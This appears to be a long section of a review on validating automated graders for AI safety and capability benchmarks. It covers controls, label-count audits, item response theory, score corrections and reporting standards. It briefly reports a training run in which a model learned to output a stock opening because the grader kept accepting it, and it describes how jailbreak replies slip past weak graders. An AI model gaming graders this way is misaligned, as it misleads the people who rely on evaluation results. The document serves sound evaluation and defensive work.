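The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Most others were close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score about 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

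Many people would treat the 77% as a ceiling, on the grounds that a grader can't agree with experts more than they agree with each other. In fact it can. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

For this to equal 77%, r must be about 87%. A perfect grader would match one expert's labels 87% of the time, because it would disagree only when the expert was wrong. It would match the majority vote of three such experts about 95% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for more experts per case. A model that matches 60% of one expert's labels would be right about 64% of the time.

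These figures are rough for TASTE, because the labels come from the most confident judgements and are probably more reliable than the scores used to check them. The assumption that every comparison has a right answer is a larger problem.

Some disagreements come from mistakes. The TASTE discussions showed that researchers had sometimes misread a proposal, which a second reading fixes. Other disagreements are about the rules, such as whether vague advice counts as harmful, and a team can settle those by rewriting the rubric. But the researchers also disagreed about whether particular techniques would work. Until somebody tries the technique, nobody knows which label is correct, and a grader can at best predict what experts would say. Having it predict how many of five experts would call a reply dangerous would be more accurate than forcing a single verdict.

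The standard also includes the rule for combining the experts' opinions. In Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the share of disputed answers depended on whether one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. It may be right to count a reply about biological weapons as harmful if even one qualified person thinks it would work. The grader's errors should then be counted against that rule, since a grader that matches the majority will miss some replies that the rule counts as harmful.

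The TASTE team and the medical team both removed contested cases, which gives cleaner labels but means the accuracy figure applies only to the cases that remain. A grader with 90% accuracy on unanimous cases might do no better than chance on the rest. Users need to know what share of cases each team removed, because the grader will still grade similar cases in use.

### When non-expert labels are enough

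Specialist knowledge adds little when the answer is visible in the text, such as whether a model refused or decoded a hidden message. Non-experts can also mark answers against an official key, as researchers did for the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law*. They can label planted errors too, because they know where the errors are, as long as the original text was correct and the change made it wrong.

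Non-experts are much less useful for deciding whether a technical answer would work. Dev and colleagues ran a small pilot with non-expert graders on essays and biology answers. In several cases, their best automated grader matched the experts' scores at least as closely as the non-experts did, for less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good argument for replacing non-expert graders with a model, but it also means that non-experts can't validate the model, because when the two disagree, the model is at least as likely to be right.

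Non-expert labels can favour the worse of two graders. Suppose 80 of 100 chemistry answers would work and the other 20 only sound right, but a non-expert labels all 100 as working. A grader that makes the same 20 mistakes will agree with every label, while a grader that matches the experts perfectly will agree with only 80. A team unsure of its labellers' accuracy can have specialists relabel a sample of the cases. The sample should include plenty of answers that the labellers marked correct, since mistakes of this kind would be among them.

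## Which audits detect a grader that approves everything?

A grader that returns the same verdict for every case has a discrimination of zero. An item checker fails this way when it calls every item valid, and an outcome grader does when it calls every reply harmful or every reply safe. Calling every reply safe is the more dangerous failure because it makes any target model look secure.

Even without knowing the subject, builders can catch many graders that approve everything. They can submit cases where the right verdict is obvious, or count how many verdicts are approvals.

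| Audit | Procedure | Result that exposes the grader | What it misses | Expert needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free answers | Submit blank or meaningless answers | It approves some of them | Fluent wrong answers | No |
| Label counts | Compare how often several graders use each label | It hardly ever uses one label | Errors that leave the totals unchanged, and failures that all the graders share | No |
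| Mismatched answers | Swap answers between questions | It approves many swapped answers | Small errors in an answer to the right question | No |
| Planted errors | Change a fact copied from a trusted source | It approves altered and original text about equally often | Errors unlike the planted ones | Only to make the errors realistic |
| Known-good controls | Submit cases known to be right | It rejects many of them | A grader that approves everything | Not if official answers exist |
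| Item response theory | Compare many models' results on each item | Strong models do worse on an item than weak ones | Mistakes that strong models share | To settle the flagged items |
| Repeat grading | Grade the same cases again | None, because a constant grader is perfectly consistent | The whole problem | No |
| Blinded expert review | Experts label a sample without seeing the verdicts | It approves cases that experts reject | Rare errors, and mistakes that experts share | Yes |

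### Content-free answers

The quickest audit is to submit answers with no content, such as a blank, a single punctuation mark or a stock opening like "Thought process:" with nothing after it. An item checker should reject any question whose stored answer is a colon, so every approval is a false positive.

Gupta and Joshi collect published results on how often model graders accept a single symbol or a stock opening as an answer. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted such answers 6.0% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. The highest rate was 95.1%. These are older models and newer ones may do better, but the larger graders were not reliably safer. Testing a grader with these inputs takes only a few calls, and is most useful when a generator learns from the grader's verdicts. In one of the training studies, "Thought Process:" eventually made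 up 94% of a model's outputs because the grader kept accepting it.

An outcome grader that always returns "safe" passes a test made up of blank replies, since a blank reply is safe. The test therefore also needs some blatantly harmful replies, which a builder can take from a published set with human labels.

### Known-bad controls

Known-bad controls with real content are a harder test than blank answers. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) used such controls to test graders of computer code. The AfterVibe system writes a specification for a program from the conversation in which a developer and an AI assistant built it. A second AI agent then rebuilds the program from the specification alone, and graders compare the result with the original. One grader is a model that checks about ten yes-or-no conditions per task, such as whether the program counts a failed read separately from a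 failed delete. Another runs tests from the original session, adapted to small differences in the new code.

To test whether these graders would approve everything, Paltenghi and Chandra gave them four kinds of code. The last column gives a suggested matching control for a safety test item.

| Code | Passed the conditions | Passed the tests | Matching control for a test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | An answer confirmed by an official source |
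| About half the changes removed | 47.0% | 42.4% | An answer with half the required points deleted |
| Unchanged, from before the work | 0% | 58.0% | An answer that only restates the question |
| Written for a different task | 1.4% | 51.4% | An answer taken from another question |

The first row is 100% because the team kept only the 72 of 81 tasks on which both graders passed the correct code. On the other nine, correct code failed because of faults in the grading, so these graders do reject some correct work.

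Only one of 70 unrelated programs met the conditions, so the conditions clearly depend on what the code does. The tests passed about half of the unrelated programs, partly because many commands only check that a program builds. Without the bad code, the two graders would have looked equally good. The tests contribute three of the six points in AfterVibe's overall score, more than any other part, so unrelated code would earn at least a point and a half on average on these tasks. Paltenghi and Chandra's main comparison still holds under other weightings.

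To apply the method to safety items, a builder can take questions with official answers and shuffle the answers so that no question keeps its own. The swaps should stay within one topic and format, because almost any grader can tell that a date doesn't answer a question about temperature. The grader then judges both the original and the shuffled pairs. Its approval rate on the original pairs minus its approval rate on the shuffled pairs is its discrimination, t − f, for this type of error.

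Planted errors are harder to detect. A builder who knows no chemistry can copy a fact from a textbook and change it. Ethanol boils at 78°C, so altered answers might give 780°C or 87°C. But the grader has probably seen common textbook facts many times in training, so it will tend to do better on these controls than on the specialist claims in a real benchmark.

A good result on crude controls doesn't show that a grader catches subtle errors. AfterVibe's conditions rejected nearly all the unrelated code but passed 47% of the code with half the changes missing. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's faulty items answer the wrong question and the other 95% contain one wrong value, and that the grader rejects 99% of the first kind but only 10% of the second. An audit using only mismatched answers would measure a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate across all the faulty items is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95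 × 90%, or about 86%.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark of 500 real bug reports. Each report comes with tests that fail on the faulty program and pass on the corrected one, so the tests satisfy a basic known-bad control by design. Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications of what the corrected code must do, and found that about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every test were still wrong for some inputs.

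One paper held its own specifications to a stricter standard, called a mutation check. The check changes one operator at a time in the correct program, such as "less than" to "greater than", and the specification must reject nearly all the altered versions. A benchmark builder could do the same to a reference answer by changing one number or one step at a time. Reporting the approval rate for each size of error shows which sizes the grader misses.

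### Known-good controls

A grader that rejects everything gets a perfect score on known-bad controls. A builder can easily create one by tightening a lenient grader's instructions too far, so the audit also needs known-good controls.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write test suites for programming problems. They ran the suites on 2,464 solutions that a more thorough set of tests had labeled correct or wrong. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. In a separate check of 164 suites by the 14B model, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution, because the model had chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong output for it.

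Builders can remove most of these suites by discarding any that reject a solution already known to be correct. Among the remaining suites, false rejections fell from at least 58% to 5% or less.

A test suite that accepts everything always survives a filter that only checks whether suites accept known-good solutions. Mistral 7B, a weaker model, wrote 164 suites. The published rates imply that about eight survived the filter and that two of those accepted every solution. The filter raised the share of suites that accept everything from about 1% to 25%, so it is unsafe to check suites against known-good solutions without also checking them against known-bad ones.

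Repairing a suite can be better than discarding it. Chen and colleagues got 3 to 11 times as many usable suites by replacing each wrong expected result with the one the reference solution returned. A benchmark builder can similarly use an official source to correct a stored answer and keep the question.

The known-good answers should come in several styles. The surviving suites written by Qwen2.5-14B wrongly rejected 1.0% of correct solutions from Qwen models, but 6.4% of those from other model families. When a question has several acceptable answers, the known-good set should include the less obvious ones, because reviewers tend to overlook gaps. When models reviewed lists of words meant to follow a simple rule, they flagged lists with an extra wrong word 30 percentage points more often than faultless lists, but flagged lists with a missing word only 9 points more often than faultless ones.

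Newer models also write graders that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write programs that judge whether each of 222 tasks, such as exchanging a customer's order or fixing a bug, has been completed. Across 19 models, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. For the nine models with more detailed records, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. The main score, t − f, is the percentage of valid solutions accepted minus the percentage of invalid ones accepted, so a program that gives every solution the same verdict scores zero. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 62.1.

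The agents had tested many of these programs, but often with examples that shared the program's mistaken assumption. In one coding task, the program rejected any fix that edited certain files, although the task allowed such edits, and every test fix the agent wrote edited a different file. Controls written by the same model that wrote the grader are therefore weak evidence, whether they are meant to pass or fail.

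Yin and colleagues also checked their controls with three dummy graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The controls are inadequate unless they expose all three. The same audit covered the existing benchmarks that supplied the tasks. As a result, the team removed 35 tasks from one benchmark because its original grader counted skipped tests as passes and so approved work it hadn't checked.

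### Counting the labels

Auditors can sometimes detect a grader that approves everything from its verdicts alone, without controls. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders from five organisations the same replies and instructions. Each set contained 900 replies to 100 harmful requests, each disguised with nine published attack methods in turn. Each grader had to label every reply "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". The reference label for each reply was the majority of three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the labels for 900 replies by Gemma 3 12B.

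| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 | 87.3% |
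| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 | 84.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B never used the "comply" label, yet it agreed with the reference on 78% of the replies. Most of that agreement came from refusals, which made up 71.6% of the reference labels. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 of the 128 replies marked compliant in the reference as evasive and the other 32 as refusals, so a developer using this grader would have reported that none of the attacks worked.

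The same thing happened with 900 replies by Qwen2.5 7B, of which Llama 3.1 8B counted 9 as compliant and gpt-oss-20b counted 223. The three small graders at the top of the table also missed most of the compliant replies in two further sets, one with new requests and one with a third target model. Another small grader, Mistral 7B, recognised none of the 128 compliant replies by Gemma.

The likely cause is the wording of the instructions. They describe an evasive reply as one that deflects into fiction, role-play or a general overview without usable detail, and several of the attacks ask for a reply in one of those styles. The small graders had to answer with a single word and seem to have judged the style, but Bin Safi did not test this explanation directly. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because gpt-oss-20b found about as many compliant replies as a model more than five times its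 size.

Bin Safi turned the label counts into a detection rule:

1. Leave out of the comparison any grader that agrees with the reference no more often than a grader that always gave the reference's most common label (71.6% for the Gemma replies).
2. For each label, find the second-highest count among the remaining graders.
3. Flag any grader that used the label at most a third as often.

The rule covers only labels that some grader gave to at least 10% of the replies. In the table, the second-highest count for "comply" is 164, so the threshold is about 55. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B fall below it, and Llama 3.3 70B is above it with 67.

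The first two steps protect against a grader that uses a label far too often. ALLaM 2 7B, a small model, labelled 435 of the Qwen replies compliant. An earlier version of the rule used the highest count from any grader, so it would have set the threshold at 145 and wrongly flagged Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled 110 compliant.

For the third target model, Phi-4-mini, the highest "comply" count was 77 out of 900 (8.6%), so the rule abstained. But Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified only 2 of the 41 replies labelled compliant in the reference, so a grader that isn't flagged may still be unreliable.

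The reference is a model and probably misses some compliant replies. Volunteers labelled samples from two of the sets, and their labels imply compliance rates of 27% and 28%, compared with the reference's 16.5% and 14.9% on the same samples. The comparison is rough because the samples were small and the volunteers counted any reply that gave the person what they asked for, however briefly, as compliant. Nobody checked whether the compliant answers would work in practice.

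The rule can also fail when the reference is bad. If Llama 3.1 8B had been the reference for the Gemma replies, a grader would have needed more than 80% agreement with it to stay in the comparison. Based on the counts in the table, Claude Opus 5 could have reached at most 80.1%, so the rule would almost certainly have excluded it.

Label counts also depend on the rules for unusual replies. Some replies explained how to protect card data when the request was to steal it. Counting these as evasive instead of as refusals added 8.9 percentage points to the share of replies that Claude Opus 5 did not label as refusals. A team should settle such rules before comparing graders.

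An item checker usually labels each item either valid or invalid, so an audit should count the items it labels "invalid". If a checker rejects 3 of 1,000 items and other graders reject about 150, the checker needs a closer look. Similar counts are only weak evidence that the checker is accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for OpenAI Moderation.

### Response patterns across many models

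When many models have already taken a test, their results can expose faulty items. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats each model as a test-taker with an ability θ. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is a different quantity from a grader's t − f. The chance that a model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For an item with b = 0 and a = 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time. If a is zero, ability doesn't affect the pass rate, so the item or its grader isn't measuring what the rest of the test measures. If a is negative, more able models pass less often, which often means the stored answer is wrong.

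Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels using answers by 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, four of which ask which response to a prompt is best. For each question, they fitted two curves for the chance of choosing the stored answer, one rising towards 100% as ability increases and the other falling towards zero. They flagged the question if the falling curve fitted better. For example, weak models might choose the stored answer half the time, as if guessing between two options, while the strongest choose it 5% of the time.

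The method flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% of those with a clear best answer were mislabelled. In one, the response labelled as better claimed that Japanese etiquette expects women to take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel attribute that label to an automatic judge that favoured long answers.

The 95% measures agreement with GPT-5.4, which decided whether each label was wrong after considering several strong models' judgments. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check the stored answers on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, so they assumed that all of them were correct. Safety questions in virology or chemistry would have the same problem.

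The method also depends on strong models being right. On a hard question, weak models may guess while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, so the method flags a correct label. For a benchmark written by a model, it is worse when the method passes a wrong label. If the stored answer for an opened ampoule is mistakenly "one hour" and the strongest models have all learned the same mistake, scores will rise with model strength as they normally do, and the item will look excellent.

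A smaller panel of models makes the flags less reliable. Among the 100 strongest flags, 98% were right with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

Item response theory can also identify redundant items and benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models. Models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark, correlated at 0.89, so running both adds little. On several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items.

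For safety items, a flat or negative curve can reveal a request that isn't harmful. Models that refuse most dangerous requests might well answer the request about dating apps, while a model that refuses at random might not. But estimates for single items are unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a basic model to half of the AdvBench results, the 25 most discriminating items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. A correction for small samples raised this to 68%.

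This kind of analysis can easily hide a grader that approves everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took each benchmark's own grader as given and removed items on which every model got the same verdict, because such items can't separate models. Land and Bikel similarly dropped 1,685 questions that all the generative models answered alike, many of them about safety. This step would also remove any item on which a broken grader always returns "safe". *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports substantial ceiling effects in safety benchmarks, so many items may have near-identical verdicts. A builder should list those items before removing them and read some of the replies.

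The graders may have influenced the main finding too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sorted the eight benchmarks into three groups, which they interpret as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. But the groups match the type of grader. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the first group, a classifier and a text-comparison model graded the two in the second, and text matching graded the two in the third. Some of the apparent differences between abilities could therefore be differences between graders. Scoring all eight benchmarks with one type of grader would help separate the two explanations.

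### Checks that a constant grader can pass

Repeat grading can't expose a grader that approves everything, because the grader will approve everything again. When Bin Safi replaced single verdicts from each of the three small graders with the majority of three verdicts from the same grader, their "comply" counts changed by at most three out of 900.

Agreement between similar models is little better. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had models audit 105 written solutions to science questions, all of them already approved by a verification system. Two pairs of openly available models accepted roughly 89% to 94% of the solutions, with kappas of 0.04 and −0.005. Two graders that accepted 89% and 94% at random would agree on about 84% of cases, which might pass for good agreement. Gupta and colleagues had no human verdicts on the solutions,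 so they treat kappa only as a measure of consistency. A kappa near zero is still a warning, since two accurate graders would usually reject the same solutions. A high kappa is much less informative if the graders share errors, as Kohli's panel did.

High overall agreement with experts is no safeguard either when most items are valid, so the builder needs the agreement on invalid items alone.

### An order for a builder without expertise

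The audits that take the least effort expose the worst graders, so it makes sense to start with them and fix the grader after any failure before running the next one.

1. Run dummy graders that always approve and always reject on the planned controls, to confirm that the controls expose both.
2. Submit content-free answers and count how often the grader uses each label. This takes minutes.
3. Take about 100 questions with official answers and submit each with its own answer and with one from another question. This gives known-good and known-bad controls from the same material.
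4. Delete parts of correct answers and plant errors from a textbook, from obvious to subtle.
5. Run graders from other developers on the same cases and compare label counts. If results from several dozen models exist, look for items on which strong models do worse, and check those against official sources.
6. Bring in domain experts.

A team needs experts at step 6 if it wants to claim that its grader catches realistic errors. The first five steps can reveal a bad grader but can't establish that a grader is good, because every control in them contains an error that a non-expert could recognise or create. These controls leave out the dangerous errors, which the builder would also believe.

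Experts should first write wrong answers that might fool a colleague. If the grader approves none of 30 such answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10% on its false-positive rate for errors of that kind. The experts can then review real items blind, including many that the grader approved, since the errors that nobody thought to plant will be among them.

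## How should scores be corrected and reported once a grader's errors are known?

A team can use expert labels to measure a grader's sensitivity t and false-positive rate f, and then use both to estimate how many replies were actually harmful. The method comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

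### Working back from the raw score

The derivation starts from the identity for approval rates, a = v·t + (1 − v)·f. For an outcome grader, a is the share of replies it flags and v is the share that are truly harmful. Collecting the terms in v gives a = f + v(t − f), so

v = (a − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a grader flags 40% of a model's replies overall, including 90% of the harmful ones (t = 0.90) and 30% of the harmless ones (f = 0.30). The true rate of harmful replies is then v = (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 16.7%. In a test of 1,000 replies, about 167 would be harmful. The grader would flag 150 of those and 250 of the 833 harmless replies, for a total of 400. A published attack success rate of 40% would therefore be more than twice the true rate.

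The corrected figure depends heavily on f, as the next table shows.

| | t = 0.85 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.25 | 25.0% | 23.1% | 21.4% |
| f = 0.30 | 18.2% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| f = 0.35 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.3% |

A five-point error in f matters much more than the same error in t because most of the replies are harmless, so a team in this position should spend most of its labelling effort on them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way of dividing the labels to narrow the final confidence interval.

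An error of five points is realistic. If experts label 100 harmless replies and the grader flags 30, the 95% interval for f runs from about 21% to 39%. With 100 labelled replies of each kind and 1,000 graded replies, the interval for the corrected rate runs from about 3% to 30%. Grading 10,000 replies instead would narrow that interval only to between 4% and 29%, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from f.

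When t equals f, the grader flags the same share of replies however many are harmful, so the formula becomes 0/0 and no statistical correction can recover v from the grader's verdicts. Collecting more verdicts would only measure the flagged share more precisely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore assumes a non-zero denominator in its analysis of the method.

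A grader that barely discriminates is almost as useless. For the lenient item checker (t = 0.98, f = 0.96), a change of half a percentage point in the approval rate changes the calculated v by 25 points.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the grader with f = 0.30 flags only 25% of a model's replies, the corrected rate is −8.3%. This may just be sampling noise, but it may also mean that the grader's false-positive rate on this model isn't 30%, in which case the correction is wrong. Many people would round the result up to zero without investigating the cause.

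### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the raw score by the grader's precision. In the example, 150 of the 400 flagged replies are harmful, so precision is 37.5% and the corrected rate is 40% × 37.5% = 15%. This removes the false successes but leaves out the 17 harmful replies that the grader missed.

Here the omission changes the result by less than two points, but the error can be very large when a grader misses many harmful replies. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, the GPT grader flagged 5 of the 134 DeepSeek replies that people judged harmful and none of the 15 they judged harmless. Its precision was 100%, so this correction would leave the success rate at 3%, compared with 90% by the human labels.

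The precision method's one advantage is that experts only need to label a random sample of flagged replies from the test itself. This gives a fair estimate of the lower limit on the harmful share. To estimate the rest, they can also label a sample of the unflagged replies. In the example, 60% of replies are unflagged and 2.8% of those are harmful, which adds the missing 1.7 points.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

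A team that already has labelled replies from an earlier test can use them to estimate t and f without labelling new ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction is then valid only if the grader's error rates are the same on the new replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that they are the same when the grader's verdict depends only on whether the reply is truly positive, and not, for example, on which model wrote it.

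Real graders often fail to meet this condition, because f is an average over different kinds of harmless reply. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 40% of hedged but harmless replies. If 90% of one model's harmless replies are plain refusals and the rest are hedged, f is about 5%. If half of another model's harmless replies are hedged, f is about 20%, although the grader is the same. An attack that makes a model answer in stories or code can also change the mix, and therefore f.

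Correcting a score with error rates measured on another model's replies can be worse than not correcting it. In the study by Song and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged about 66% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, close to the 72% that people judged harmful. Correcting that 66% with the grader's error rates on DeepSeek (t = 81%, f = 60%) would reduce it to about 30%. The 60% is a rough estimate from 15 replies, but a team with a small labelled set would have no better estimate.

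Correcting scores is even riskier when comparing two models. Collot and colleagues showed that when the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by t − f. Correcting both scores with the same t and f therefore divides the raw difference by t − f, which makes it larger but keeps its sign whenever t is above f. If the raw scores rank the models wrongly, this correction keeps the wrong ranking and makes the gap between them look more decisive.

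Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data, though on academic questions rather than safety tests. Two graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, the grader Mistral Large had a discrimination (t − f) of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under Mistral Large, in percentage points.

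| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared rates, a model that was 5 points ahead appeared to be 33 points behind. Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to use. The last method, described below, got the direction right, though its interval also missed the true value.

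Fiedler recommends measuring t − f on each model and checking whether the two values clearly differ. A clear difference rules out sharing the rates between models, but sharing isn't necessarily safe without one. On mathematics questions, the values did not clearly differ, yet shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of reply, so that a change in the mix of replies distorts the corrected score less. This is expensive because each additional kind of reply needs its own expert labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate itself, and one version of its method lets them vary by kind of reply. It also notes that most existing evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's verdicts as correct or rely on rules of thumb, such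 as varying the prompt and combining the answers.

### Combining expert labels with automated verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates. Experts label a random sample of replies from the current test, and the grader judges those replies along with many others. The estimate is

grader's average on the unlabelled replies + average of (expert verdict − grader verdict) on the labelled ones

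The second term measures how far the grader is off on this particular test and removes that error.

Suppose the grader judges 10,000 replies and flags 40% as harmful. Experts label another 200 replies from the same test and find 35 harmful, or 17.5%. The grader flags 84 of those 200, or 42%, so it overstates the harmful rate by 24.5 points. Subtracting 24.5 points from 40% gives a corrected rate of 15.5%.

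The estimate is right on average, but it isn't necessarily precise. A grader that disagrees with the experts often adds noise of its own, and the combined estimate can then be less precise than the expert labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the usual solution, which is to give the grader only partial weight λ:

estimate = expert average + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled replies − grader's average on labelled replies)

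The best weight λ depends on how strongly the two sets of verdicts correlate. If the grader caught 32 of the 35 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 52 of the 165 harmless ones, the best λ is about 0.35.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 17.5% | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 15.5% | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 16.8% | 2.4 |

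With the best weight, the 10,000 automated verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 50 more expert labels would. This gain is modest, but the verdicts are inexpensive.

### How many expert labels a grader can save

With very many automated verdicts, the gain depends only on the correlation ρ between the expert's verdicts and the grader's. Each expert label becomes worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. A correlation of 0.46, as in the example, gives about 1.27. Making each label worth two requires a correlation of 0.71.

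Dorner and colleagues proved that this factor can't exceed two when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. In other words, the team still needs at least half the expert labels it would have needed without a grader, however many automated verdicts it collects. The result has the following conditions:

- The expert and the grader both give yes-or-no verdicts. A slightly weaker version of the result covers graders that give scores on a scale.
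- Experts label cases drawn independently and at random from the same source as the rest.
- The estimate must be unbiased, meaning right on average.
- The model's true score and the grader's error rates lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Consider a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a grader that rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. The correlation is 0.67, so each expert label is worth 1.8 labels without the grader. If the grader instead approved five wrong answers and rejected five right ones, it would still make ten mistakes, but the correlation would be 0.44 and each label would be worth only 1.25. The limit arises because the grader makes as many mistakes as the model, so its verdicts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

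In a safety test, the share of safe replies takes the place of model accuracy. If 98% of a model's replies are safe and the grader agrees with experts on 96%, the saving is again at most half, as long as the grader flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones. This limit will often apply to graders of well-protected models.

In practice, the savings in expert labels were smaller than the theory allows. In tests on general knowledge and chat responses, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The theorem also applies to any cheap substitute for the expert, including hired workers, so replacing the automated grader with non-experts does not avoid the limit.

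A Rogan–Gladen estimate with borrowed error rates can use fewer new labels than the theorem permits, but only because it assumes the rates transfer. If they don't, the estimate is biased.

Agreement figures aren't enough to rank models either. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 93% agreement can be off by up to 7 points in either direction, and the direction can differ between models. Without knowing more about the grader's errors, a team could safely rank two models only if their true scores differed by more than 14 points. Dorner and colleagues also give a case where the ranking reverses completely. Suppose each question has two options, and several models get right everything the grader gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong. The grader marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so models with more correct answers get lower scores.

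### What to disclose

Readers can check a correction only if they know how the grader performed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for what AI companies should report about tests of chemical and biological capability. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each item in the standard has a minimum level and a full-credit level, and three items concern automated graders.

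| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name the model used as the grader | Also describe any extra training or other changes |
| Process | Describe the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judges an answer | Also give an example prompt, and say how many times the grader scored each answer and how the team combined the scores |
| Validation | Say whether the team compared the grader with human experts, with another grader or with nothing, and describe any experts | Also give an agreement statistic and say whether it covers all the cases or some of them |

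Another item covers who wrote the grader's answer key or rubric, what qualifications they had and whether anyone checked it. These details would reveal many benchmarks written without domain expertise.

The standard rates how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A company that never validated its grader can still get full credit on the third item by briefly explaining why it didn't. The agreement statistic may also miss the errors that matter most. A rank correlation, one of the suggested statistics, would be a perfect 1 for a grader that scored every answer one point too high. None of the three items requires t and f, so a report could get full credit and still leave readers unable to correct the score.

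Bin Safi, whose study compared eight graders on identical replies, proposes a minimum list for any published jailbreak success rate:

1. The exact grader, its size, the number of verdicts per reply and the rule for combining them.
2. The number of replies the grader gave each label.
3. The full grading instructions, and how much any revision of them changed the score.
4. The rules for replies that are not refusals but contain nothing harmful.
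5. The randomness settings of both models, and how often the grader contradicts itself.
6. The benchmark that supplied the requests, and how the researchers filtered them.
7. Details of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none.
8. The rate of compliance alongside the rate of replies other than refusals.

The last item guards against choosing the more flattering of two definitions. Successive decisions about the grading rules raised one grader's rate of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, but its compliance rate barely changed (21.8% to 22.0%). Bin Safi's own paper meets seven of the eight items and falls short on the first only because Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models.

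This list takes almost no effort to follow, so researchers are more likely to use it. But they can satisfy item 7 by admitting that nobody checked the labels. Fiedler's checklist fills part of this gap because it includes the grader's sensitivity and specificity (1 − f) with confidence intervals, whether the score is raw or corrected, and whether the error rates come from the same model.

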